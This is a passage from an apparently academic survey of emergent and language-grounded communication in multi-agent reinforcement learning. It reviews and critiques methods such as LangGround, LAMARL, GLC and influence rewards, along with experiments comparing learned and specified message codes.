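| Neural DNF-MT | Basic facts, or an encoder that learns them | The rules, and sometimes the predicates |
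| Thomas and Saad's signalling game | The form of the listener's formulas | The causal description and the code |

Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat the predicates, and the way to compute them from what the agent observes, as "known a priori", which they call a standard assumption in the literature. One of their rules tells an agent to pick up a key if it has the same colour as the door. Without a predicate for matching colours, nobody could write this rule and an agent couldn't discover it, however long it trained. A designer who includes the predicate has done part of the agent's work by deciding that colour matters.

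The same problem arises in the hunt if the designer supplies a predicate for the prey's position but none for its heading. A then can't tell B in a single statement which way the prey is running. A could report two successive positions, but B could work out the direction only if the rules allow B to compare them. Agents trained on reward could develop their own symbol for the heading.

Veronese and colleagues reply that their predicates don't have to be complete, because the rules only guide the agent and it can learn to do without them. Experiments by Murari and colleagues partly support this, since incomplete rules helped or hurt depending on the task and on how training used them. In one task the agent had to deliver both coffee and mail, but its rules covered only the coffee. Agents trained with a penalty for departing from the rules got higher returns than those using plain PPO. In a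 task with coloured balls, the rules covered only one of two sequences, and the same penalty made agents do worse than plain PPO. Using the rules to adjust action probabilities helped with the balls. In the coffee and mail task, it led to fast early learning but a lower final return than the penalty.

An alternative is to let the network invent its own predicates. In the corridor with doors, Baugh and colleagues put an encoder in front of the logic layers and trained both together. Out of 32 agents, 26 learned to finish the corridor, and 25 of those had policies that translated into working rules. One of the rules was

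`action(toggle) :- a_3.`

Toggling opens a door, but a reader can't tell from the name `a_3` what the agent must see before toggling. Baugh and colleagues therefore search for the smallest set of raw observations that would define each invented predicate. This search is practical for a view of nine cells but much harder for a camera image. Without such a definition, the rule is as hard to interpret as a hunter's symbol 2.

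## Teaching agents to use human language

An invented predicate like `a_3` is hard to interpret because the network was not trained to use names that anyone else would recognise. Under the fourth view, agents avoid this problem by learning words that people already share.

Early attempts nudged agents towards human categories without teaching them any words. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a game in which a speaker sees a picture and a listener has to pick it out from several. If both see the same photograph of a dog, the speaker can succeed by describing its brightness or background. The experimenters therefore showed the listener a photograph of a different dog, so that the speaker would have to convey something closer to "dog". *Purity*, the share of pictures that belong to the most common category for their symbol, rose only slightly, to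 45%. The experimenters also alternated the game with image classification, which teaches the speaker human categories directly. Newer methods also teach agents directly, by adding examples of human language to training on reward.

### Learning from a language model's conversations

*Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2024) gets its examples from a large language model. In its method, LangGround, several copies of the model first play the team's task through a text interface. The interface describes in English what each copy can see and what the others have sent, and the copy replies with an action and a message. The prompts explain the task but give no advice on coordination. The dataset $D$ from these games pairs each observation and action with the message the model sent.

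Reinforcement learning agents then learn the same task. Their messages are vectors of 256 numbers, and each agent has a gate that decides whether to send one. An *embedding* model, which gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, converts the sentences in $D$ to the same format. Whenever an agent's observation and action appear in $D$, training pulls its message $c$ towards the embedding $c_h$ of the matching sentence:

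$$L = L_{RL} + \lambda \sum_t \sum_i \big[1 - \cos(c_i^t, c_h)\big]$$

The first term is the usual loss from reward, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if the sentence's embedding is (1, 0) and the agent sends (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.4. Changing the message to (0.8, 0.6) halves the penalty. To read a message, a person looks up the sentence in $D$ whose embedding points in the most similar direction.

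Every translation is therefore a sentence the language model once wrote, rather than one the agents compose. The cosine also ignores vector length, so (6, 8) gets the same penalty and translation as (0.6, 0.8). But receivers average the vectors they get, so longer vectors have more influence. Agents could use length to communicate information that the translation leaves out.

Li and colleagues tested LangGround on two hunts and a bomb-disposal task. In one hunt, predators can see one cell away. In the other, they see only their own cell and depend much more on messages. In the bomb task, three specialists with different wire cutters search several rooms for bombs, and each bomb has its own sequence of colours to cut. The specialists need to share requests and plans as well as sightings. Over three training runs, LangGround did about as well as the best other methods in the hunts and finished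 the bomb task in fewer steps than any of them.

Learning from language did not reduce the agents' performance, but Li and colleagues' explanation makes this weaker evidence for language itself. They point out that $D$ records a competent player, and they think the extra loss also teaches agents to act like that player, so some of the benefit may come from imitation. This explanation is also hard to reconcile with their assurance that the language model's mistakes don't directly affect the agents' play, since only its messages enter training. Mistaken messages can still worsen the policy through the extra loss.

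The agents' messages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the language model's sentences for the same situations. Similarity stayed at 0.78 to 0.82 when the prey appeared in four cells that Li and colleagues had left out of training. However, a message can be very close to the right sentence and still send a partner to the wrong cell. In the example they give, the prey was at (1,1), but the agent's message translates as a plan to converge on (1,0). Similarity also depended on how many states the training examples covered. On a 10 × 10 grid, it fell from 0.78 when the examples covered every state to 0.19 when they covered a quarter.

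In the most demanding test, two trained agents worked in a team with a language model that stood in for a person. The figures are the average number of steps to finish over 24 episodes.

| Team | Hunt | Blind hunt | Bomb disposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All LangGround | 4.3 | 10.9 | 22.0 |
| All language models | 6.8 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
| LangGround and a language model | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| aeComm and a language model | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
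| Silent agents and a language model | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

LangGround agents made better partners than silent ones, most clearly in the blind hunt. Their advantage over aeComm agents, whose messages mean nothing to a language model, is less clear. The aeComm agents did better in the bomb task. LangGround led by 1.8 steps in the first hunt, but results varied so much between episodes that the standard error of this difference is also about 1.8. Teams made up only of language models were the fastest at bomb disposal, the hardest task, so the LangGround agents had not matched the models they learned from there.

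### Learning to describe and to act together

In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues train agents to send messages in words, without using a language model. In their method, LAMARL, the agents learn from examples produced by an *oracle*, a set of handwritten rules that turns any observation into the correct description. For the hunt, the vocabulary is "prey", "north", "south", "east", "west" and "center", so hunter A would learn to report "prey north east".

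Each agent has an encoder that turns its observation into a list of numbers. One network selects what to communicate, and a decoder puts it into words. The messages go to every agent, where another network converts them back into numbers for the policy. PPO trains the policy, while two further losses teach the language. The first is for speaking:

$$L_{\text{caption}} = -\sum_k \log \hat p(t_k \mid o, t_0, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

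Here $t_k$ is word $k$ of the oracle's description of observation $o$, and $\hat p$ is the probability the agent assigns to that word given the earlier ones. If A assigns "prey" a probability of 0.9, "north" 0.6 and "east" 0.5, the loss is $0.11 + 0.51 + 0.69 = 1.31$. The loss is 0 when A assigns every correct word a probability of 1.

The second loss is for listening. It takes a batch of situations $\mathbf{o}_j$, each made up of the whole team's observations, together with their descriptions $\mathbf{l}_j$:

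$$L_{\text{match}} = \sum_{j \ne k} \cos\big(E^V(\mathbf{o}_j), E^L(\mathbf{l}_k)\big) - \sum_j \cos\big(E^V(\mathbf{o}_j), E^L(\mathbf{l}_j)\big)$$

$E^V$ encodes what the team sees, and $E^L$ encodes the words that describe it. Training moves each description's encoding closer to the encoding of its own situation and further from the others. The losses differ greatly in size, so the method divides each one by its value at the previous update. If one loss was 2 and another was 0.1, their weights become 0.5 and 10, and both count equally.

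Both language losses also train the encoders that the policy and the critic use. To say "prey north", an agent has to keep track of the prey's direction, which it also needs for hunting.

Toquebiau and colleagues ran five tasks, with seven training runs each:

- Four predators hunt two wandering prey on a grid.
- Four agents collect gems whose colour shows whether one, two or three agents must lift them.
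- Two agents look for a pair of landmarks of the same colour, seeing only the cell they stand on.
- Two agents each have to reach a landmark that only the other one knows.
- Two predators hunt one prey in a continuous space.

LAMARL agents had the best final performance in all five tasks and learned fastest in three. They started slowly in the search for matching landmarks. Their messages contained 1.19 words on average. A report of one prey takes at least two words, so agents must have sent little or nothing at many steps.

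The competing agents sent two or four real numbers at every step. That is more data than one or two words but still a narrow channel for a neural network, and wider vectors might have closed part of the gap. One competitor, EC-LangGround, was Toquebiau and colleagues' own adaptation, "inspired by" LangGround. Its messages had four numbers instead of 256, and it used the oracle's descriptions instead of a language model's conversations. It beat the other competitors in most tasks but did no better than silent agents at finding matching landmarks. These results don't show how LAMARL would compare with Li and colleagues' original LangGround.

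Toquebiau and colleagues also looked at how the agents represent a situation just before they speak. They grouped observations by the oracle's description and calculated a *silhouette score*, which compares an observation's average distance $a$ from its own group with its distance $b$ from the nearest other group:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

An observation that is 2 units from its own group and 5 from the nearest other group scores 0.6. LAMARL agents averaged 0.59, while EC-LangGround agents averaged 0.06, which means that their groups largely overlapped. In every LAMARL run examined, the four compass directions lay around "center", with "north east" between "north" and "east". However, the difference in scores overstates LAMARL's advantage, because the groups come from the descriptions that its agents were trained to produce.

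### Are the words doing the work?

To separate the effect of learning language from that of communicating, Toquebiau and colleagues trained several variants on an 18 × 18 hunt. Some learned the language but sent no messages. Others sent the oracle's perfect descriptions, with or without learning to produce them. Another group sent its raw observations.

Agents that learned the language but stayed silent did better than silent agents that didn't learn it. Agents that sent perfect descriptions also did better if they had learned to produce them. So learning the language helped the agents hunt, regardless of what they sent. Agents that sent their own descriptions did about as well as agents that sent perfect ones, which suggests that they had learned to describe accurately. Agents that sent raw observations did worse than all those that sent words, even though raw observations contain everything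 a description does and more.

This is the best evidence in LAMARL's favour, but I think it shows only that agents benefit when a person chooses the right categories and labels every observation with them. The agents begin with no knowledge of English, so if the oracle replaced "north" with "symbol 17" throughout, every loss would stay the same and the agents would learn in the same way. The English words matter only when someone who knows English reads or writes a message.

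A common language helped agents from different training runs work together. Toquebiau and colleagues formed teams of four, ranging from agents that had all trained together to agents that each came from a different run. They ran each kind of team for 25,000 episodes. LAMARL teams had the highest success rate at every level of mixing, and their rate fell only moderately as teams became more mixed. The rate fell further for agents with invented codes, including EC-LangGround agents. This fits Lewis's account of convention, since all the LAMARL agents had learned one convention from the same oracle. Even silent agents did slightly worse in mixed teams, so some of the decline probably comes from different habits of movement.

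The researchers then wrote messages themselves. They put trained agents on an empty grid, told them that there was prey in one of the four directions, and measured the change in each action's probability:

$$c(a) = \frac{p(a \mid \text{message})}{p(a \mid \text{no message})} - 1$$

If "prey north" raised the chance of moving north from 0.2 to 0.3, the relative change would be 0.5. The agents generally moved more often in the direction named in the message. The effect was less clear for "prey west", because these agents already tended to move west when they received no message. The test shows positive listening to words a person typed, but it covered only four messages and one team.

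### Short symbols tied to sentences

LangGround's vectors take a lot of data to send, and LAMARL depends on a handwritten oracle. Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, try to avoid both problems with a method called GLC. Its agents send short discrete messages, as aeComm agents do, but training also ties these to sentences from a language model. The full loss is

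$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + \lambda_A L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_R L_{\text{recon}} + \lambda_C L_{\text{contra}}$$

The policy loss comes from reward, and the reconstruction loss is the same as in aeComm. For the alignment loss, a small network converts the discrete message into a vector of 256 numbers, and training pulls that vector towards the language model's sentence, exactly as in LangGround. The language model only writes the examples, so the agents can work without it afterwards.

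The last term is a *contrastive* loss, which is meant to make all the agents use the same code. For the message vector $m_i$ of one agent it is

$$L_{\text{contra}} = -\frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{m_h \in H} \log \frac{\exp(m_i \cdot m_h / \rho)}{\sum_{m_z} \exp(m_i \cdot m_z / \rho)}, \qquad \rho = 0.1$$

The set $H$ contains the other agents' messages from the same episode, up to five steps earlier or later. The sum in the denominator runs over all other messages in the batch, including those from other episodes. Suppose there are only two other messages, one in $H$ with a similarity of 0.9 and one from another episode with a similarity of 0.5. The fraction is $e^9/(e^9 + e^5) \approx 0.98$, and the loss is 0.02. If both similarities were 0.9, the loss would be 0.69.

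This loss pulls teammates' messages together even when they see different things. That could be a problem in the blind hunt, where a predator that has found the prey should send a very different message from those still searching. Du and colleagues' tests are consistent with this concern. In both hunts, agents took longer as the weight on the loss rose from 0.1 to 1. Removing the loss also made them slower, so a little of it seems to help.

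A GLC message takes 32 bits, while a LangGround message of 256 numbers takes 8,192. Du and colleagues compared the methods on the three tasks that Li and colleagues used, with the hunts on a 5 × 5 grid. Each cell below gives the average number of steps, followed by the most bits that one agent could send in that time.

| Method | Bits per step | Hunt | Blind hunt | Bomb disposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
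| GLC | 32 | 4.5; 144.0 | 8.7; 278.4 | 14.9; 476.8 |
| aeComm | 24 | 5.4; 129.6 | 10.6; 254.4 | 19.4; 465.6 |
| VQ-VIB | 58 | 7.2; 417.6 | 15.9; 922.2 | 18.4; 1,067.2 |
| LangGround | 8,192 | 5.3; 43,418 | 10.8; 88,474 | 19.1; 156,467 |

GLC was the fastest in every task and performed best on larger grids. With ten predators and four prey on a 20 × 20 grid, GLC teams succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 58% for aeComm teams and 40% for LangGround teams.

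### Checking GLC's claims

In Du and colleagues' results, aeComm needs fewer bits than GLC in all three tasks, including 129.6 against 144 in the first hunt. This contradicts their statement that GLC's total communication is substantially lower than that of every method they compared. GLC is faster than aeComm but communicates slightly more. GLC's reported communication is far lower than LangGround's, but the LangGround figure assumes that agents send every number at full precision and never use the gate that lets them stay silent.

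GLC's lead in speed also depends heavily on the schedule, which raises the weight on reconstruction from 0.01 to 0.1 during training. With the best fixed weights, GLC took 5.28 steps in the first hunt, almost the same as LangGround's 5.3. In the bomb task it took 20.85 steps, which is slower than LangGround, aeComm and VQ-VIB. Du and colleagues compare fixed and scheduled weights directly only in the blind hunt, where the schedule reduced the average from 9.62 steps to 8.71.

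They describe the schedule as "explore then compress", but a higher weight on reconstruction favors messages that keep more of the observation, which works against compression. VQ-VIB has a separate penalty for detail. GLC has none, so the fixed size of its messages limits how much they can carry. The total sent in the blind hunt fell from 307.8 to 278.7 bits because the agents finished in fewer steps. Both figures are the number of steps times 32, so the messages themselves stayed the same size.

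The theory behind the loss has a similar problem. Du and colleagues want a message $C$ to be informative about three targets: the task $Y$, human language $L$, and the other agents' messages $C'$. They justify a separate loss for each by claiming that

$$I(C; Y, L, C') \ge I(C;Y) + I(C;L) + I(C;C')$$

This fails when targets overlap. Take just two of them, and let both $Y$ and $L$ be whether the prey is in the north or the south, with equal odds. A message that names the right half carries 1 bit about $Y$ and 1 bit about $L$, so the right-hand side is 2. But knowing $L$ adds nothing once $Y$ is known, so the left-hand side is only 1. The correct rule for two targets is

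$$I(C; Y, L) = I(C;Y) + I(C; L \mid Y)$$

where the last term counts only what the message tells us about $L$ beyond $Y$. The claimed bound does hold for targets that are independent of one another. In GLC they overlap by design, because the prey's position matters to the task, appears in the language model's sentences and ought to appear in teammates' messages too. Adding the separate terms counts that one fact up to three times. The losses may still work well together, but the derivation doesn't explain why.

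The evidence that people could read the messages comes from two scores, cosine similarity and *BLEU*. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases a sentence shares with a reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. To calculate it, Du and colleagues translate each message into the nearest sentence in the dataset and compare that sentence with what the language model said in the same situation.

| Task | Cosine, GLC | Cosine, LangGround | BLEU, GLC | BLEU, LangGround |
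|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind hunt | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Hunt | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Bomb disposal | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Du and colleagues report the same LangGround figures as Li and colleagues, including the margins of error, but with the results for the two hunts swapped. If the original labels are correct, the BLEU scores in the first hunt are nearly equal, at 0.54 and 0.52. Li and colleagues also present their figures as gains over methods without language, while Du and colleagues treat them as the scores themselves.

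A more serious problem is that both papers measure similarity against their own training data. The alignment loss rewards agents for high cosine similarity to the language model's sentences, so a high cosine shows that training worked. When Du and colleagues removed that loss, cosine similarity fell to 0.06 and BLEU to 0.04. Neither score measures whether a person would understand a message or act correctly on it. A sentence with the wrong coordinates can still get a high BLEU score if it matches the reference in every other word.

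Du and colleagues also tested mixed teams of two trained agents and a language model. GLC teams needed 7.9 steps in the hunt, 14.2 in the blind hunt and 18.7 in the bomb task. They took fewer steps than LangGround teams in all three tasks, but in the two hunts the differences are well within the variation between episodes. The advantage over aeComm is clearer in the blind hunt, where aeComm teams took 17.7 steps. This is reasonable evidence that a language model can follow GLC's messages once they have been matched to sentences. However, the matching relies on the same dataset, so the agents can only send a partner messages that the language model once produced.

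### Listening to free-form messages

A person who joins a team won't stick to six words or to the sentences in a dataset. They may say "stay away from the left side" or "danger on your left", and a small policy network can't recognize that these mean much the same thing. A large language model could, but it may be too slow for an agent that has to react at once.

In *Semantic Encoders Enable Robust Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a short paper in the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues use a language model to prepare training data but not to make the agent's decisions. The language model generates many wordings of the messages an agent might receive. Sentence-BERT, an existing embedding model, turns each wording into a long vector. A *variational autoencoder* then learns to compress these vectors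 into a few numbers from which it can roughly rebuild them. Finally, PPO trains an agent that receives this short code alongside its ordinary observations.

They tried this in two simulated tasks in which a scripted partner sends the agent messages warning of hazards. In one, the agent lands a spacecraft while avoiding danger zones it can't see, and receives each message as 2 numbers. In the other, it drives on a motorway where another vehicle is about to merge, and receives each message as 32 numbers.

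| Task | Average return with messages | Average return without messages | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | −3.36 | −7.40 | 0.47 |
| Merging | 18.17 | 13.98 | 0.31 |

The agents benefited even from wordings that had not appeared in training. However, they were compared with agents that received no messages and so lacked information they needed, which made it easy to show a benefit. The comparison doesn't show how much performance the agents lose by receiving free-form sentences instead of a fixed symbol for each danger. The autoencoder also learns without reward, so like aeComm's it keeps whatever helps rebuild its input. "Danger on the left" and "danger on the right" share most of their words but require opposite actions, and a very short code could fail to distinguish them.

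Srikanth and colleagues assume the partner's messages are always correct. They plan to train agents with less reliable partners, so that the agents learn to filter out noisy or misleading messages. Their agents only receive messages, while LangGround and GLC agents can also reply, at least through a translation.

Language can also let a person change a team's plans partway through a task. *Hierarchical* reinforcement learning divides control between a policy that chooses subgoals, such as which area to search, and another that carries them out. *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026) uses a language model to help choose the subgoals. The share of correct choices rose from roughly 60% to nearly 90%. When a person sent new instructions, the agents adapted, usually within one or two decisions, in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% for agents without the language component.

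### The price of a teacher

All these methods need a source of language. With LAMARL, a person writes a vocabulary and an oracle for each task. The hunts need six words, collecting gems needs nine, and finding matching landmarks needs eleven. Toquebiau and colleagues argue that the language should describe only what matters for the task, so the designer must already know what that is. Their hunting vocabulary has no word for the prey's heading, which leaves the same gap as a missing predicate. The oracle's rules are easy to write in a simulator, where they can read the prey's position directly. For a robot with a camera, someone would first have to build a system that recognises the prey, or label images by hand.

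A language model saves most of that work because nobody has to specify what each message should mention, but researchers then have to trust the model's choices. In Li and colleagues' first hunt, teams of language models took 6.8 steps, while trained LangGround agents took 4.3, so the language model isn't always better at the task than the agents that learn from it. If the model misreports a position, the error enters the dataset, and the similarity scores won't reveal it because they use the dataset as the reference.

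Coverage may be a bigger obstacle as tasks grow. Du and colleagues collected 1,362 examples for the blind hunt. A predator on a 5 × 5 grid has 50 possible observations, counting only its own position and whether the prey is there, so the examples can cover nearly all of them. On a 20 × 20 grid it has 800, and a predator that can see its surroundings has many more. Similarity fell sharply when Li and colleagues grounded only some of the states, which suggests that agents can't fill in large gaps by themselves.

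Examples also help agents keep using words in their ordinary sense while reward trains the same network. Without them, agents may start using familiar words in unfamiliar ways, a problem called *language drift*. Li and colleagues point out that the examples could come from people instead of a language model. Du and colleagues used about 1,500 for the bomb task, which a few people could write. The agents would then at least learn from a record of how some human teammates talk instead of a guess.

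## Whether to learn messages or specify them, and what they should describe

Examples of human language, handwritten oracles, and predicates all determine much of a team's communication code before training starts. Preparing them is worthwhile only if the agents would otherwise learn a worse code or none at all. Two recent experiments compared learned and specified messages directly and reached opposite results about which worked better.

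### Two comparisons, two winners

Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, started two agents in fixed corners of a 5 × 5 grid. They had to stand on a randomly placed treasure at the same time. Each saw its own position and the treasure, but not its partner. Success earned 10 points, each step deducted 1, and episodes lasted at most 100 steps. At each step, each agent sent one of four symbols. In one condition, the agents learned from reward what to send. In the other, a fixed rule chose the symbol based on which quadrant the treasure was in relative to the sender.

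Zhang trained the agents for 500 episodes in each of ten runs. Over the last 100 episodes, pairs with a learned code needed 28.7 steps on average, 34% fewer than the 43.2 needed by pairs with the fixed code. Zhang overstates this difference in the conclusion as "50.5% fewer steps", when 50.5% is how many more steps the pairs with the fixed code needed.

Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, used two agents and two goals on larger grids. The agents have 200 steps to occupy different goals, and each sees its own position and anything up to two cells away. In the learned version, an agent sends one bit per step, and only reward shapes what it means. In the engineered version, the agent first imagines its next three steps. It turns its observation and its partner's last message into a list of numbers $z_0$, samples an action from its own policy, and computes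 the list that would follow:

$$a_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z_k), \qquad z_{k+1} = \text{ReLU}\big(W[z_k \oplus e(a_k)] + b\big)$$

Here $e(a_k)$ represents the action as numbers, $\oplus$ joins two lists, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training determines the values of $W$ and $b$. Another network then summarises the three imagined states in a message of eight symbols, each from a vocabulary of eight.

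| | Zhang | Hill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learned message | 2 bits per step | 1 bit per step |
| Specified message | Treasure's quadrant, 2 bits | Summary of an imagined future, 24 bits |
| Training runs | 10 | Not stated |
| Result, learned | 28.7 steps | 30.8% success (10 × 10), 12.2% (15 × 15) |
| Result, specified | 43.2 steps | 99.9% success (10 × 10), 96.5% (15 × 15) |
| Result, no messages | Not tested | 0% on both grids |

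### Why the winners differ

A competent pair could solve either task without communicating. Zhang's agents both see the treasure, so each can walk to it and wait. This takes at most eight moves, and fewer than six on average. Even allowing for the 10% of moves that the agents made at random, both groups were far from mastering the task. There was no group without communication for comparison, so it's possible that both codes hurt performance and the learned one hurt it less.

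Agents could solve the task without communicating, although Hill and colleagues take their silent agents' 0% success rate as a sign that it requires communication. Each agent could patrol a fixed loop, stop on the first free goal it sees, and move on if its partner is already there. Two agents moving at random on the 10 × 10 grid would succeed in roughly 3% of episodes, so the silent agents had learned behaviour worse than random movement. Both experiments therefore measure which messages help a struggling learner, rather than which code would work best for a well-trained team.

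Zhang's specified code probably lost largely because it was a poor one. The receiver already knows where the treasure is, so the quadrant tells it only roughly where its partner is, which it doesn't need to know. The result is therefore weak evidence about specified codes in general. Zhang also reports an entropy of 2.6 bits for the learned code and 1.8 for the fixed one, and calls the learned code more complex. But the entropy of a four-symbol code can't exceed $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. After 300 episodes two of the symbols made up 77% of use, which limits the learned code's entropy to about 1.8 bits.

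Zhang also draws a conclusion about Jerry Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking uses a language-like format. Zhang argues that agents who thought this way would lose little by speaking in such a format. The experiment is a weak test of that claim because Zhang trained separate agents under each code, so no agent switched between them, and because four symbols without grammar are hardly a language.

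Exploration was much harder for Hill and colleagues' agents. On a 5 × 5 grid, even random movement sometimes brings both agents to the treasure, so learning can start without a code. On the larger grids, reward was rare, and the sender and listener also faced the joint exploration problem, in which neither gains by using the channel first. Hill and colleagues widened the learned channel to as much as four tokens with 100 values each, but success stayed at or below 1%. Only channels with two or three possible messages did better. The learned code also failed when each agent could see only its partner's goal, even though that goal was an obvious thing to communicate.

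Even where the learned channel worked, it may not have helped much. On a 6 × 6 grid where agents could see three cells away, they succeeded 31.9% of the time with their messages and 30.3% when the experimenters replaced every message with a 0. Hill and colleagues don't report this test for the larger grids.

"Specified" also means different things in the two experiments. Zhang fixed what each symbol means, whereas Hill and colleagues fixed only how an agent produces its message and left the meaning of all 24 bits to be learned from reward. Their result therefore compares two learned codes, one of which is produced by a network with a helpful structure. It isn't clear that imagination is what helps, because the training they describe has no term that compares the imagined states with what happens next. The extra layers may simply make a better network. Giving the learned sender the same network,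 without the imagined steps, would help to settle this.

### A fairer test

A fair comparison would give both senders the same number of bits, the same observations, similar networks, and equal time for training and tuning. It would include a team that sends no messages and a team that receives shuffled ones, to check that the content matters. It would also test several specified codes, since a single poorly designed one could make specified messages look worse than they are. The LAMARL variants, which separated learning a language from sending it, come closer to this than either experiment above.

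*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) meets more of these conditions. It fixes both the engineered sender and a learned channel at 2 bits per decision and uses 25 seeds for each environment. Starting a learned run with the weights of a receiver trained on the engineered code raised its score by 0.295. The learned sender could therefore represent a working code and keep using it, but could not find one while no receiver understood it. This is the best evidence here about why learned codes do worse than engineered ones, and it suggests a compromise in which the listener is first trained on a specified code and training then continues with reward. The paper also finds that the value of messages depends on how the agents are physically coupled, with no detectable benefit when the coupling is rigid.

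Specifying a code has advantages besides performance. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) argues that people can diagnose failures more easily in a hand-designed protocol. Researchers can also separately vary what a message contains, how often agents send it and how much of it is new, whereas all three tend to change together in a learned code. The paper acknowledges that learned protocols can adapt to pressure from adversaries that a designer didn't anticipate.

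### Telling a partner the plan

Hill and colleagues' title recommends communicating plans instead of percepts. Their experiment doesn't test this choice, because neither sender is limited to reporting what it sees. But there is a good argument for communicating plans. If both agents can already see two goals, neither learns anything from a description of them, and they may still walk to the same one because neither knows what the other is about to do.

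The idea is older than their paper. In Kim, Park and Sung (2021), *Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each agent imagines its own future and sends a summary of it. According to the survey *Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent imagines this future with two learned models, one that predicts what the other agents will do and one that predicts what the agent will observe as a result. An attention network then selects the most important parts of the imagined path.

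Messages about plans have a weakness that messages about observations lack, because agents may change their plans after hearing each other's. Suppose A and B both announce that they are heading for the northern goal. Each hears the other, changes its plan and goes south, where they collide. *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* (2021) calls this "message deceiving", although neither agent intends to deceive. Its remedy is one-way sharing, in which A commits to a plan and tells B, and B adjusts without replying. With more agents, who leads whom has to be learned in training, and the chain of leaders and followers can't contain loops.

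Hill and colleagues' agents have a milder version of the same problem. An agent samples its real action and the first action of its imagined plan separately. If its policy gives two moves equal odds, then half the time the announced plan begins with a different move from the one the agent makes. The message also arrives a step late, by which time the plan may have changed.

*IntNet* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, uses two rounds of messages. The cars first exchange what they observe and a "fingerprint" of their current policies. Each car then predicts what it will observe over the next few steps and shares that prediction, which can draw on the first round of messages. A scheduler decides which cars need to communicate in each round.

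### Rewarding influence

A designer can also leave the subject of messages open and reward their effect. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an agent extra reward whenever it changes what others do. Agent $k$ receives $\alpha e_k + \beta c_k$, where $e_k$ is its reward from the environment, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights, and the influence reward is

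$$c_k = \sum_{j \ne k} D_{KL}\Big(p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\ \Big\|\ \sum_{\tilde a_k} p(a_j \mid \tilde a_k, s_j)\, p(\tilde a_k \mid s_j)\Big)$$

The first distribution gives the probability that agent $j$ takes each action $a_j$, given what it observes, $s_j$, and what $k$ did. The second averages this probability over the actions $k$ might have taken instead. The reward is large when the two distributions differ.

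Suppose A either moves or waits, with equal probability. B goes north with probability 0.9 if A moves and 0.3 if A waits. Averaged over A's two actions, B goes north with probability 0.6. When A moves, its influence reward is

$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.33 \text{ bits}$$

When A waits, the same calculation gives 0.27 bits. The average, 0.30 bits, is the mutual information between the two agents' actions. If B went north with probability 0.6 whatever A did, A would earn nothing.

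The influence reward is the same whether going north helps B or harms it, and Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent might influence others in uncooperative ways. They think messages avoid this, because a listener that gains nothing from a message can learn to ignore it, and the speaker then loses its influence. In their version with a communication channel, the formula uses $k$'s last message in place of its action. The influence reward trains only the choice of symbols, and each agent learns its physical actions from the environment's reward alone.

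They tested the idea on two games in which agents earn individual rewards by collecting apples. In *Cleanup*, somebody has to clean a river before apples will grow. In *Harvest*, the agents share a limited supply. Agents with the influence reward earned more as a group than agents without it, whether or not they had a message channel. In Cleanup, the best results came from training the symbols on influence alone, with $\alpha = 0$.

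One agent even developed a code without a communication channel. It moved only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour that saw it move could infer that there was an apple out of view. The other agents wandered while they waited, so their movement didn't indicate whether there was an apple.

Some of the evidence about the messages is less convincing. Jaques and colleagues found strong coordination between symbols and listeners' actions only at moments of above-average influence, which made up less than 10% of steps. Since influence measures how much a symbol changes an action, selecting those moments almost guarantees a link between the two. They also found that the agents who were influenced most earned the most, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. That fits their view that messages carried useful information, but better-trained agents might both be influenced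 more and earn more. The learning curves show the best settings they tried, with five seeds each.

Rewarding influence has worked less well for other researchers, including Eccles and colleagues in their game with handwritten digits. Hill and colleagues tried rewarding messages that changed the partner's estimate of its future reward. A large bonus disrupted learning of the main task, and a small one had no effect. Jaques and colleagues warn that their argument relies on repeated contact. A speaker that misleads its partner loses influence over time, but that doesn't deter it from misleading a partner it meets only once.

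To calculate its influence, an agent must know how others would have reacted if it had acted differently. Jaques and colleagues first got this from the other agents' networks. In a later version, each agent learns to predict its neighbours' next actions by watching them, and estimates its influence from those predictions. It receives the influence reward only when the neighbour is in view, because its predictions are poor otherwise. These agents still did better than agents without it, so the method can work when agents train separately.

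### Modelling what a teammate sees and wants

A hunter that sees prey has no reason to report it to a partner that can see it too. In the small hunt, A could skip such messages if it could work out what B sees. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others *theory of mind*. In *ToM2C* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2021), agents use a simple form of it to decide whom to contact and what to send.

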